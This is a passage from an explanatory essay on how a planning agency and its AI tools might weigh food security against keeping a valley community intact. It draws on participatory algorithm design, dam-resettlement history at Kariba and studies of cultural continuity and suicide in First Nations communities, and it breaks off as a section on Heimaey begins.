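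The agency can also give people the whole Pareto front to choose from. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues did this for donated livers. They simulated hundreds of rules for how far a liver should travel to reach a sicker patient, discarded those that did worse on every count, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

Wang warns that a front does not show which choices are hard. Suppose a Plan E, which moves 4,999 people and produces 5,257 tonnes, were added to Plans A, B and C. It would be on the front because it produces one tonne more than Plan B and moves one person fewer than Plan A. Hardly anyone would find it hard to decide whether to move 3,999 more people than Plan B for one more tonne of grain, but the software cannot distinguish this choice from a real dilemma. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the related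 objection that Pareto methods only postpone the weighing. That is true, but it is useful to postpone it until people can see the actual plans.

A range of weights rules out plans like E without claiming that one weight is correct. Planners who cannot agree on a weight may still agree that some weights are absurd. Plan B wins at every weight from 1 to 5 tonnes per person moved, so if the agency accepts that range, it can choose Plan B without agreeing on a number. If the range is 0.5 to 6 tonnes, each of the three original plans wins at some weight within it, so none of them is ruled out.

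Plan D shows that the agency also needs a rule for which plans survive. Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, would keep an option only if it is best by at least one of the relevant standards. Amartya Sen's rule, which he calls maximisation, keeps any option that is not worse than another. If a plan counts as worse only when the same rival beats it at every weight in the range, the two rules give these results:

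| Range of w (tonnes a year per person moved) | Best at some weight (Levi) | No single rival better at every weight (Sen) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | B | B |
| 1 to 6 | B, C | B, C |
| 0.5 to 6 | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |

Plan D remains an option in the last row because Plan A is better only at low weights and Plan B only at higher ones. Sen's rule seems better here, since residents may have good reasons to prefer Plan D and no single alternative is better at every weight.

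Wang proposes building the range into an AI system as a set of scoring formulas with slightly different weights. The system would rank one plan above another only if every formula did. This passes the small-improvement test because, with weights from 0.5 to 6, the formulas rank Plans A and C differently, even after Plan A gains 10 tonnes. Wang has not built or tested such a system. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value cannot represent parity, so the method may not capture her theory even if it gives a planner sensible results.

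### Hard choices in AI research

In the leading attempt to apply Chang's theory to AI, *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that AI cannot resolve choices between options that are on a par and should not try. He starts from the fact that machine learning needs an objective function. One score can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another, so no objective function can represent options as on a par.

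Goodman's main example is hiring software. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and some of the conditions behind them cannot all be met at once except in special cases. Goodman infers that certain definitions are on a par. This does not follow, because two definitions can conflict even if one of them is better. His conclusion is also too broad for an optimiser that returns several plans, since the software can treat tonnes and the number of people moved as quantities. The conclusion applies much better to a system that must choose one plan.

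Wang criticises both Goodman and Chang for not saying which AI systems they mean and for proposing nothing that could be built. Chang has since started to address the second complaint. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her one-year project with engineers on simplified models that flag hard choices for people to settle. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she argued that forcing a ranking on the options in such choices distorts people's values, and accepted that redesigning AI to avoid this would be expensive. Wang points out that a self-driving car cannot stop to consult its passenger at every hard choice, but an agency that takes years to plan a grain scheme has time to consult people.

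Asking a language model which plan is better raises the ranking problem again. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. When the ranking didn't settle the question, the models almost always chose one anyway, usually the bundle with the top-ranked item, even if it contained only that item and the other contained twenty. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped, but it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer even when the ranking did settle the question. The four models, which also included GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest.

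A model's answers may also come from more than one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla and Thompson (2026) studied seven models that sometimes preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A mixture of several consistent rankings often explained these choices better than one ranking with random errors. An agency that uses a language model as an adviser should therefore ask the same question many times and examine the spread of answers, because the average could hide two strong, opposite preferences.

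### Whether every choice reveals a weight

Many economists would reply that the agency cannot avoid weighing food against continuity. If it chooses Plan B over A and C, it has acted as if sparing one person from moving were worth between 0.876 and 5.256 tonnes a year. It might as well choose the number openly, so that the public can criticise it.

This objection is strongest when the agency decides many cases. Suppose it chooses Plan A in one valley and Plan C in an identical one, because it judges neither plan better. It gains 8,760 tonnes and moves 5,000 people. Choosing Plan B in both valleys would have gained 10,512 tonnes and moved only 2,000 people. The agency produced less food and moved more people because it treated each valley as a separate hard choice.

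A pluralist can avoid this by planning the two valleys together. Of the six possible combinations of Plans A, B and C, only A in one valley and C in the other does worse than another combination on both goals. The agency still has to choose among the remaining five, so consistency narrows its options but doesn't determine how much weight to give food relative to continuity.

The pluralist can also deny that the implied number measures anything that existed before the choice. Wang imagines someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. They may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or been undecided and then come to prefer it by thinking about what they wanted. An observer sees the same booking in all three cases, but it reflects an existing preference only in the first.

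Chang explains that people settle hard choices by making commitments, which create new reasons. Someone who commits to philosophy over law gains a reason to be a philosopher. Similarly, a parliament that chooses Plan C and promises the residents that they can stay gains a reason to turn down next year's slightly better grain scheme. The weight its choices imply for continuity has risen, although nobody has changed their mind about the importance of food. An optimiser that learned its weight from past decisions would treat convictions, promises and arbitrary picks alike, and then apply the result to a valley where the government had promised nothing.

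Commitment also helps when the agency can change plans over time. If neither A nor C is better, the agency may replace Plan A with Plan C before work starts, and a year later replace C with a version of Plan A that yields 60 tonnes less than the original. Each switch looks permissible, but the valley ends up with a worse plan than it started with. A promise to the residents would block the second switch. Anders Herlitz, a Swedish philosopher, objects that theories like Chang's can still permit such losing sequences unless they add further conditions. The agency could add one by recording the plans it has dropped and refusing any plan worse than one of them.

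Chang's theory fits best when people choose for themselves, as with a career. If a ministry commits itself to grain, 5,000 other people have to move, and if it commits itself to the valley, others may go hungry. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) treats hard choices in the design of AI systems as political, because the people involved have different interests and unequal power. If no weight is correct in advance, the agency's expertise in crops and software gives it no special authority to make the commitment for everyone.

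## The case for letting the affected people decide

The people whose homes or meals depend on the plan could decide for themselves how much weight to give community continuity against food security. Supporters of this answer want the agency to stop searching for the right weight and set up a fair way for these people to choose one. They think people have more reason to accept a plan they helped to make than an identical plan a designer chose for them.

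### Fair principles in place of true ones

The best-known statement of this view in AI research is *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel. Following John Rawls, he observes that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live, which evidence and argument alone will not reconcile. Even if a planner discovered that utilitarianism was true, she could not convince everyone, so an optimiser that applied it would impose her values on people who reject them. Gabriel thinks this could become a form of domination when the technology is powerful. He therefore wants designers to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair.

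Gabriel considers three ways to find principles for AI. The first is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. But rights against violence have wider support than rights to goods such as food, and in the valley both sides can appeal to human rights. The second is to ask what people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. Gabriel suspects they would favour the worst off, so the agency would have to decide whether an evicted farmer ends up worse off than a person who goes hungry without the grain. The third is to combine people's actual views, by adding up their preferences or by voting and discussion. Mathematical results show that no method of adding up preferences meets every reasonable condition.

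A weakness of the procedural view is that people also disagree about procedures. Gabriel's argument starts from the idea that people are free and equal, and a village elder who believes that elders should decide may reject that premise. Someone also has to choose the procedure, and this will usually be the agency. The procedural view therefore reduces how much the designer imposes on others but does not eliminate it. This is still a gain, because people who dislike the result of a vote can try to win the next one, whereas they would have no vote on values fixed in a formula.

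The software can also limit what people can decide. Gabriel notes that systems built to maximise a score suit utilitarian theories better than rights-based ones. If the valley's optimiser accepts only weights, the agency cannot enter a right to refuse, even if residents vote for one. The agency therefore has to ask people what kind of rule they want before it builds the system.

### Who counts as affected

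Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Warren (2017) explains that this "all-affected principle" is appealing because people who have no say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are subject to forces they can hardly control.

The principle is difficult to apply because the list of affected people depends on the decision. Under Plan C nobody moves and nobody receives extra grain, while Plan A affects tens of thousands of people, so the agency cannot use the outcome to decide who may vote. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), the political philosopher Robert Goodin restates a solution he proposed in 2007, which is to include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. That is nearly everyone on Earth, and he accepts that the ideal is a single worldwide electorate. He argues that extra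 voters do no harm because people with no stake who vote on their interests will vote at random. He concedes that a world electorate may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people's sympathy for strangers is so limited.

A global food plan would affect almost everyone, if only through the price of grain, so billions of other voters would far outnumber the valley's 5,000 residents. Even if only the residents and the 40,000 people who would receive full rations could vote, the residents would have one vote in nine. People with tiny stakes would also tend to vote together. The fourteen million customers in the earlier example all have a reason to vote the same way, because each gains slightly from cheaper bread.

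One remedy, which Angell and Huseby examine, is to weight each person's vote in proportion to how much the decision affects them. On the earlier well-being scale, a resident loses 28 points by moving and a hungry person gains 7 from a full ration, so a resident would get four votes and a recipient one. Plan A still beats Plan C by 40,000 votes to 20,000. Plans A and B tie, because the 4,000 extra people who would have to move have 16,000 votes in total, the same as the 16,000 extra recipients.

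If people vote for their own interests and their votes are proportional to their stakes, counting the votes is the same as adding up gains and losses, so the results match the utilitarian ones. The agency would also have to measure the stakes before the vote, which is the judgement it wanted to hand over. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have proposed giving everyone equal voting power to divide among many decisions as they like. People would then reveal their own stakes, although those who face several threats at once would have less voting power for each.

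Goodin also points out that future people have interests but cannot vote. He suggests guardians who are close enough to know and care about those interests, as parents are to their children. Parents in the valley could speak for children who might inherit the fields. But the children of hungry families need guardians too, so guardianship adds voters on both sides.

The alternative is to let each existing community decide its own affairs. Goodin rejects this because democrats would then have no grounds to object to a community where only one person in a thousand can vote. In the valley, only the residents would decide, which would in effect give them the right to refuse. A vote cannot settle whether the electorate should be the residents or everyone affected, because it would first have to be decided who could take part in that vote.

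### How an algorithm for donated food took votes

The closest worked case is from Pittsburgh, where volunteers for the charity 412 Food Rescue drive donated food to organisations that serve people in need. A staff member chose which organisation received each donation. Staff tended to remember the organisations they had used recently, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

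*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff to design an algorithm for these choices. The researchers modelled the views of 23 people, 15 of whom completed every stage. None had a background in programming.

Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and chose which one in each pair should get the food. The recipients differed in travel time, the number of people served, and the neighbourhood's income, poverty and access to fresh food. They also differed in how recently and how often they had received food, and some participants took account of the type of food on offer. The researchers withheld addresses and types of organisation because these might have prompted biased guesses about the race or age of the people served.

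From these answers, software estimated how much each factor mattered to that person:

score = b₁ × travel time + b₂ × poverty rate + … (one term for each factor)

The numbers b₁, b₂ and so on are the person's own weights. Suppose one organisation is 10 minutes away in an area with 10 per cent poverty, and another is 30 minutes away in an area with 40 per cent. Someone who subtracts one point per minute and adds one per percentage point of poverty scores them 0 and 10, and picks the one in the poorer area. Someone who subtracts two points per minute but still adds one for poverty scores them −10 and −20, and picks the nearer one. The valley's agency uses the same kind of formula, but with one weight for everybody.

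Participants also wrote scoring rules by hand and later compared them with the software's models. Ten of the 15 thought the software's model represented them better, and the other five chose their own rule. One man kept his rule although it predicted only 76 per cent of his choices on new pairs, against 90 per cent for the software's model. He believed policy should follow principles, and he did not trust his own case-by-case answers.

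One staff member concentrated on travel time when she compared the pairs, but emphasised income and poverty when she wrote rules. The way the researchers asked therefore affected the values they recorded. An agency that surveyed the valley could get one weight by asking about principles and another by asking about particular families, and it would have to show people both results before using either.

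For each new donation, every person's model ranked all the eligible organisations. The Borda rule then turned each ranking into points, with more points for higher places, and added them up. All but one of the participants thought that a group's share of the votes should depend on its role. On average, they gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Only three employees took part, so each had about 15 per cent, more than all the donors combined. The software showed the twelve organisations with the most points to a dispatcher, who made the final choice.

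The same method would still need a weight in the valley. Suppose hungry people rank the plans A, B, C and residents rank them C, B, A, with two points for first place and one for second. Plan A wins if the hungry have more than half of the votes, and Plan C wins if the residents do. People would then dispute how many votes each group should have instead of how many tonnes a home is worth.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled between March and August 2018:

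| | Staff's actual choices | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in recipients' areas (dollars) | 42,255 | 40,275 |
| Median distance per delivery (miles) | 6.15 | 5.5 |

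The charity had worried that spreading food more evenly would mean longer drives, but in the simulation the drives became slightly shorter. The staff's choices were therefore not on the Pareto front, and the algorithm could improve both equity and efficiency. All three plans for the valley are on the front, so voters would have to decide who loses.

The test does not show that participation caused the improvement. An algorithm that chose at random among suitable organisations spread the food still more evenly, with an inequality score of 32. A single analyst with a complete list of organisations might also have done better than the dispatchers working from memory. The simulation assumes that each chosen organisation would have accepted the food.

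There is better evidence that taking part changed people's attitudes. Participants said that it increased their trust in the algorithm and the charity, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. That is a reasonable response, and an agency that involves people in its decisions should expect some loss of trust.

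The people who would eat the food had no models of their own, partly because the recipient organisations often lacked reliable contact details for them. The groups that did take part broadly agreed, since all valued short drives and wanted to favour people in greater need. Lee and colleagues did not know how the method would work among sharply divided people, and thought public discussion might also be necessary.

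They expected little cheating because each participant's model would vote on many unpredictable donations, so participants could hardly tell which false answers would get them the results they wanted. The valley faces one big decision, and residents can easily work out which answers would put Plan C first.

### Participatory work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tried participation in many more AI projects, though seldom so early in the design. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 of them. Researchers usually started the collaboration, and most participation took place while teams were building datasets or after the system was in use. Teams mostly recruited people who would operate the system or label its data. In the valley, this would mean asking planners to test the software and paying residents to label satellite photographs, without asking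 either group whether food should outweigh homes. In a few projects, communities had started the research or helped to define the problem. Kim and colleagues chose the projects for variety, so their review does not show how common each practice is.

For *Feeding the Future* (2026), the policy organisation Aspen Digital asked 98 people who work on hunger to choose repeatedly between strategies for improving food security, from a list of 53. The survey avoided mentioning AI so that participants would not start from a particular tool. The top strategy was to make land governance more inclusive through participatory policy and legal processes, and the next was to make governments more transparent about how they run food systems. This result gives some reason to doubt that participation is a luxury for hungry countries.

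Aspen Digital surveyed practitioners rather than hungry people. Many of them worked on North America, so Aspen Digital gave more weight to answers from regions with more food-insecure people. The correction was sensible, but somebody still had to decide whose answers counted for more, even in a survey about participation.

Language models can help large groups deliberate. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. A model read a small group's opinions on a political question, drafted a joint statement, and revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards, though none of the participants stood to lose a home.

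The UN's food security panel, HLPE-FSN, warned in 2026 that AI summaries can obscure minority views and amplify the authorities' preferred story. Suppose 4,900 residents of the valley write about compensation and 100 write about a burial ground. A summary of the main themes could easily omit the burial ground, although it may be the only objection that money can't resolve. Tessler's team found that its statements did include dissenting views, so a well-designed system can avoid this omission. The agency should still publish the original comments and let the 100 check how the summary describes their views.

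### When participation changes nothing

Mona Sloane and colleagues (2022) used the term "participation washing" for participation that benefits designers at the participants' expense and makes it look as if people had consented to an undemocratic decision. The HLPE-FSN panel describes a similar risk with "listening platforms", which collect people's views without changing any decisions. For example, an agency that had already chosen Plan A could ask residents what colour they want their new houses to be, then report that thousands had taken part.

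Supporters can fairly reply that these are complaints about bad participation, but there is also little evidence that good participation improves results. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, support participation in government AI but acknowledge limited evidence that it leads to responsible systems. The case for participation therefore rests more on people's right to a say than on proof of better outcomes.

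The timing of residents' involvement is easier to fix. Jacob van Etten, who directs digital inclusion research at the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, compares AI systems to buildings, whose energy efficiency depends mostly on the first sketch. Fleischman and colleagues made a similar point about restoration maps. Residents need to join before the agency defines the optimiser's score, when they can still propose their own goals, constraints and plans, or object to using an optimiser at all.

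Participation also takes time, which poor people may be unable to give unpaid. The four main sessions in Pittsburgh took each person at least four hours in total. If all 5,000 residents of the valley gave as much, that would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, and some of it might fall during the harvest. Payment would let more people attend, but they may hesitate to criticise the plan if the agency pays them. An independent body could instead pay everyone the same amount, whatever they said.

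The agency can check whether participation had any effect by publishing its plan beforehand and explaining every later change. Saxena and colleagues describe how Boston recorded the changes it made to projects in response to public comments. Even a long list of changes can be trivial, so whether participants could have stopped the project matters more. By 2021, at least 20 places in the United States had passed laws that put police purchases of surveillance technology under public oversight, and these laws slowed the purchases. A similar law for the valley could require public approval of the optimiser's objective before the agency buys the software. Abeba Birhane and other critics likewise ask whether participants gain power, which attendance figures do not measure.

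### When a community wants something terrible

A process that follows people's wishes can still produce an atrocity. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a satire about "mulching", in which a company turns people, especially the elderly, into nutritious slurry to improve food security. The company asks 32 communities whom they would like to mulch and trains its AI to match the answers. The results table compares the rate at which the system mulches women, immigrants, disabled people and others with the rate each community prefers, and a smaller difference means the system is better "aligned".

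Hong and colleagues object to treating the choice of values as a technical problem when this allows a harmful system to go ahead. They explain in a footnote that they do not think all alignment work is evil. The company in their satire never asks whether anyone should be mulched, discards complaints from its data, and gives each victim ten seconds to appeal. The satire is therefore partly about fake participation, and defenders of a fair process can reply that a fair process would not treat the victims this way.

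That defence is incomplete, because a fair vote can also produce a very bad result. Suppose Plan B would remove one of the valley's five villages, and all 5,000 residents vote on which one. Four villages could vote by 4,000 to 1,000 to send away the fifth, perhaps because its people belong to a despised caste. Everyone would have had a vote, and the software would have carried out the result exactly. A supporter of the procedure could object only by saying that some things are not open to a vote. Gabriel's premise that people are free and equal gives a reason for such limits, but using it means relying on a moral principle as well as a procedure.

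Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a fixed "floor" that no preferences may override. Under their proposal, an AI system should solve the user's problem competently, but only in ways that are factually accurate, honest and lawful. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, and argue that an AI that matched such views would help keep corruption going. Above the floor, they accept that communities may legitimately choose differently, for example in how they trade off growth against conservation.

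The floor probably does not tell the agency how to choose between food security and community continuity either. It would still be useful, because it forbids invented harvest forecasts and forged consent forms. But it would not stop an eviction that the agency announces honestly, carries out competently and bases on a law that applies to everyone. Kazeev and Phan say that limits on lawful but harmful requests should remain, but those limits do not follow from the four parts of their floor. To protect the fifth village, the agency would have to add a rule about how it may treat people, such as a ban on removing a group because of its caste.

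The floor also has a legitimacy problem, because the people bound by it did not choose it. Kazeev and Phan answer that a legitimate process can approve bad rules, and that ordinary AI training already reflects the values of whichever raters a company happened to hire. They propose publishing each version of the floor with its reasons and letting affected communities challenge it. This is sensible, but someone must then decide which challenges succeed, and that again requires a procedure that people accept.

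Letting the affected people decide is compatible with a floor of protections that no vote can override, if the floor protects people's ability to take part. A rule that no majority may kill, starve or silence a minority is easy to defend to anyone who believes in fair votes, because dead or terrified people cannot vote. Agreeing on whether the floor should also forbid removing people from their homes is much harder. Residents will say it should, while people who need the grain may say such a ban would settle the dispute before anyone voted.

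### A federation that keeps its own data

Most of these projects invite people into a process that somebody else owns, but in the Maradi region of Niger, a farmer-led federation runs its own research. The federation, FUMA Gaskiya, has tens of thousands of members and involves well over a thousand farmers in its research at a time. According to the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *No one has to lose* (2026), it keeps the data and invites outside researchers selectively, on its own terms.

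FUMA Gaskiya could negotiate with researchers from a strong position because the federation already had its own leaders and could analyse its own data before the researchers arrived. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, researchers worked with an existing charity and asked people to help design its algorithm. The participants had real influence over the scores, but they did not run the charity or its database. If FUMA Gaskiya's members dislike a project, the federation can refuse to share its data. Some Indigenous institutions claim similar control, and HLPE-FSN points to the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada, whose principles are ownership, control, access and possession of data.

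In the valley, a federation like this could test the agency's claim that each hectare would yield 3 tonnes more. It could also propose plans that the optimiser missed, such as better seed on existing farms or a canal route that leaves the villages intact. Van Etten argues that the best solutions are ones no single party could have designed. Farmers' knowledge can sometimes reduce the number of people who must move for any given amount of grain. But once no one can find further improvements, growing more grain will still require moving more people, so it is too optimistic to promise that no one has to lose.

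The account of FUMA Gaskiya comes from a research organisation that advocates such arrangements, and it describes who holds the data but does not measure whether this helps members eat better. Holding data gives farmers much less power than holding land. A government can map fields by satellite without asking anyone, and it can clear a valley however good the farmers' records are. The federation's control protects its members most when outsiders need their cooperation, as researchers do, and least when the state wants only their land. It does nothing for hungry people elsewhere, who rarely have their own federation to check the agency's figures or propose another plan.

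## What people lose when a community is broken up

All four positions depend on what happens to people who have to move. The utilitarian calculation used an invented fall in well-being, from 64 to 36. Residents can hardly give informed consent, or vote sensibly, without knowing how earlier moves turned out. If food or money could replace everything people lose, the agency could add the cost to its budget. Much of the evidence comes from dam projects, because governments have moved millions of people to make way for dams and anthropologists have followed some of them for decades.

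### The Gwembe Tonga since 1956

The longest record comes from the Gwembe Valley, on the Zambezi River between what are now Zambia and Zimbabwe. In 1956 the anthropologists Elizabeth Colson and Thayer Scudder began studying its Tonga-speaking farmers, who were about to lose their land to the Kariba Dam. Younger researchers have continued the work, which is the longest-running systematic study in Africa, according to the Gwembe Tonga Research Project (2008). NewsDay's *The forgotten river people of Binga* reports that the dam displaced about 57,000 people, 34,000 in Zambia and 23,000 in Zimbabwe.

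The Gwembe Tonga's most valuable land was by the river. SES Library's *Valley Gwembe Tonga*, a summary of the first fieldwork, describes small gardens that the Zambezi flooded every year, so farmers never had to rest the soil and could harvest a crop in the dry season. About two thirds of the residents sampled had rights to a garden on the river bank, though the average garden covered less than a quarter of an acre. River gardens made up only a tenth of the cultivated land, so a land-use model that counts hectares would give them little weight, even though they produced food in months when the bigger fields could not.

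Food was already insecure in the Gwembe Valley before the dam was built, which makes it harder to say how much of the later hunger the dam caused. *Resilience as a Way of Life in Gwembe Valley* (Colson, 2011) reports that in the worst famines people sent elderly relatives away and sometimes let them starve, and that early in the twentieth century families traded small children for food. Good land had been scarce since the 1930s.

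In September 1958, men with spears charged the officials enforcing the move, and police killed eight villagers and injured 22, according to the Colonial Secretary's statement in Hansard (1958). His successor reported in Hansard (1959) that at Lusitu, one of the new settlement areas, two outbreaks of dysentery had killed 61 of 6,000 people, and 37 women and children in five villages had died from a plant poison. Nobody had established how they came to swallow it. The Tonga ate many wild plants, including some that were toxic until processed, so they may have misjudged plants in country they did not know. The minister had no figures for ordinary deaths, so the full effect on mortality is unknown. He also said that 21,000 people in other areas had settled down.

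In March 1966 Scudder reported in *Manmade Lakes and Social Change* that the settlers had needed about two years to prepare enough farmland to feed themselves and had relied on famine relief until then. He was still hopeful, because fishing on the new lake had greatly raised living standards.

The later findings are much gloomier. *Historical Change of Neighborhood Community and Marriage Range of Gwembe Tonga* (Ishimoto and Miyazaki, 2012) described an area of Zambia where older villages held the fertile land along a river and newcomers had to settle on unfarmed ground. The newcomers soon ran short of land, and from about 1990 many moved again, up the escarpment. *Chronic Uncertainty and Momentary Opportunity* (Cliggett and colleagues, 2007) described half a century of increasing environmental and political uncertainty, in which people learned to expect the worst. Across the lake, *Thayer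 Scudder's Four Stage Framework, water resources dispossession and appropriation* (Matanzima, 2022) traced the poverty of Zimbabwe's Tonga to the colonial government's decision to shut them out of the lake's resources. In 2013, IPS's *Electricity for All but Those the Kariba Dam Displaced* reported that most resettled villages still had no electricity, although the dam was built to generate it.

An inspector who visited during the fishing boom might therefore have wrongly called the move a success. It would also be wrong to blame the dam for everything that went badly afterwards, because the study didn't track a matched group of people who stayed, and the whole country went through hard times. A summary of the 1995–97 research, published on the grant database Grantome, lists inflation, internationally imposed economic cuts and AIDS among the pressures on rural communities, alongside forced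 resettlement.

### What the Tonga could take with them

Before the move, the Tonga's main community was the neighbourhood, a group of 300 to 2,000 people with its own shrines and ritual leaders. These leaders regulated the farming year, including the harvest of certain wild crops. Chiefs and village headmen had less influence because colonial governments had created their posts and many Tonga saw no reason to obey them. Officials still relied on the chiefs and headmen to organise the removal. The lake then covered ancestral shrines, and the families who had looked after them could not take them to the new settlements.

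The neighbourhoods partly survived. Half a century later, Ishimoto and Miyazaki could still assign the resettled villages to five neighbourhoods that had existed before the dam. They also found that in three resettled villages, 31 to 37 per cent of couples with both partners from the lakeside area came from the villagers' own neighbourhood. In three villages that had never moved, the figure was 38 to 56 per cent. The lower figures may mean that moving loosened local ties, but six villages are a small sample, and the two groups may have had different marriage customs before the move.

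Other changes had little to do with tradition. Some villages split because relief agencies gave each village the same amount of food aid regardless of population, so two small villages received twice as much as one large one. A planner who counted villages would have mistaken these splits for a sign that community life was flourishing.

The Tonga readily adopted ox-ploughs, new maize varieties and guinea fowl when these suited them, and Colson did not think they were attached to every old custom. She objected to change that other people imposed. In her 1971 book on the resettlement, which Cochrane quotes in *Social Consequences of Resettlement & Relocation*, she wrote that "massive technological development hurts" and that planners largely ignored this.

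### Hunger as a result of displacement

In *Eight Main Risks*, Michael Cernea, a sociologist who worked at the World Bank, describes how forced moves can make people poor. People can lose their land, jobs, homes and access to common property such as pasture and forest. They can become socially marginal, go short of food, and fall ill or die sooner. Their community can also disintegrate, so that they lose the networks through which they helped one another.

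Losing a community can make food insecurity worse. A Tonga family whose grain ran out could ask relatives and friends for more, and anyone who refused while their granary was visibly full could be accused of sorcery. In a bad year, people also went to stay with kin on the plateau. If a move scatters those relatives, the family can go hungry even with the same harvest as before. Community continuity is therefore valuable partly because it stabilises people's access to food, and extra grain can replace that benefit only if somebody delivers it reliably in bad years.

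Food insecurity is on Cernea's list because resettled people often arrive before their new land can feed them. Scudder found this in Ghana and Egypt as well as at Kariba. A year after some Ghanaian communities moved for the Volta Dam, the government's farming programme was well under way in only one of 52 planned settlements. In Egypt, the state had reclaimed less than a tenth of the promised farmland when the Nubians moved for the Aswan High Dam.

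The valley's agency could make the same mistake. Feeding all 5,000 residents for two years while they prepared new fields would take 5,000 × 0.219 × 2 = 2,190 tonnes, a quarter of one year's extra grain under Plan A. If they never recovered and needed full rations permanently, the extra grain would feed 35,000 outsiders instead of 40,000. Plan A would still greatly raise aggregate food security, so an optimiser that scores plans only by the total would accept it even if it left every resident dependent on relief. Cernea criticised this kind of accounting, in which some people receive the benefits while others bear the harm. Cernea's *IRR* recommends using his list at the start of a project, so that planners find the risks of poverty before the design is fixed.

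A list of risks does not show how often they come true. Scudder's *The Future of Large Dams* (2005) compares 50 dam resettlements, 44 of which had enough information to judge the outcome for most of the people who moved:

| Living standards of the majority | Dams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 3 | 7% |
| Restored to their earlier level | 5 | 11% |
| Worsened | 36 | 82% |

Of the dam projects Scudder studied, 18 per cent at least restored living standards. He did not choose the dams at random, and researchers may be more likely to study disasters than successes, so the rate for all dams could be higher. IIED's later review, *Resettlement from large dams*, also found that the great majority of publications described bad or inadequate outcomes. Lenders had repeatedly tightened their rules since the 1990s, but the review found no confirmation in scientific journals that this had made the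 people affected better off.

World Bank evaluators judged, however, that resettlement had succeeded in China, even in remote Yantan, where a dam displaced 43,200 people. They credited officials' clear commitment to restoring settlers' incomes, an idea that was only beginning to gain acceptance in India. This is good evidence that competent governments can protect incomes, but it does not show whether the settlers still had a working community.

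### Youth suicide and control over community life

The best-known attempt to directly measure the value of continuity is Chandler and Lalonde's *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), a study of Indigenous communities in British Columbia. In their theory, adolescents change so fast that they can lose the sense that their future self is still them, and with it a reason to protect that self. A culture that connects past and future may help them through this period, so Chandler and Lalonde expected fewer suicides in communities that had done more to preserve or rebuild their culture.

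They had no direct measure of culture, so they used six markers from government records and information from the communities. These showed whether each of 196 communities had made early efforts to secure title to its traditional land, had won a large measure of self-government, had a building for cultural use, and had some control over schools, health care, and police and fire services. They then compared suicide rates among people aged 15 to 24 from 1987 to 1992:

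| Marker | Yearly rate per 100,000 where present | Where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Land claims | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Health care | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Cultural facilities | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |

Communities with none of the markers had a youth suicide rate of 137.5, and those with all six had no youth suicides in the period. More than half of the 196 communities had no youth suicides, so suicide is not a problem of Indigenous life in general.

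These rates are based on few deaths. In a community with 100 young people, one suicide in five years gives a yearly rate of 200 per 100,000. Self-governing communities had 2,201 young people, so a yearly rate of 18.2 per 100,000 over five years amounts to two deaths. At the rate of the other communities, there would have been about 13. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but the rate of zero in communities with all six markers is fragile, because one death would have changed it.

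The comparison also cannot show what caused the difference. A community with less poverty or more united leadership may find it easier to win self-government, and may have fewer suicides whether or not it does. Suicide rates varied with location, from 78.2 in remote communities to 147.4 in urban ones, and the rates in the table are not adjusted for location or income. Chandler and Lalonde acknowledged that some third factor might explain the link.

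Chandler and Lalonde later repeated the analysis with data from 1993 to 2000 and found the same pattern (*Cultural Continuity as a Protective Factor against Suicide in First Nations*, 2008). They also added two markers, including local control of child welfare services. The repeated result makes chance a less likely explanation. But the same researchers studied the same province, and any lasting advantage some communities had in the first period could have continued into the second.

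None of this research compared people who moved with people who stayed, and most of the markers measure control over land and institutions rather than the survival of old customs. If the link is causal, taking away the valley's council and school could do serious harm even if every house were left standing, and residents who organised their own move might keep much of what protects them.

### Two moves that raised earnings

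Evidence from Iceland suggests the opposite. In January 1973 a volcano erupted beside the town on Heimaey, an island whose roughly 5,000 people lived mainly from fishing. Everyone fled, and the eruption destroyed about a third of the houses. Owners received compensation, and most residents eventually returned.

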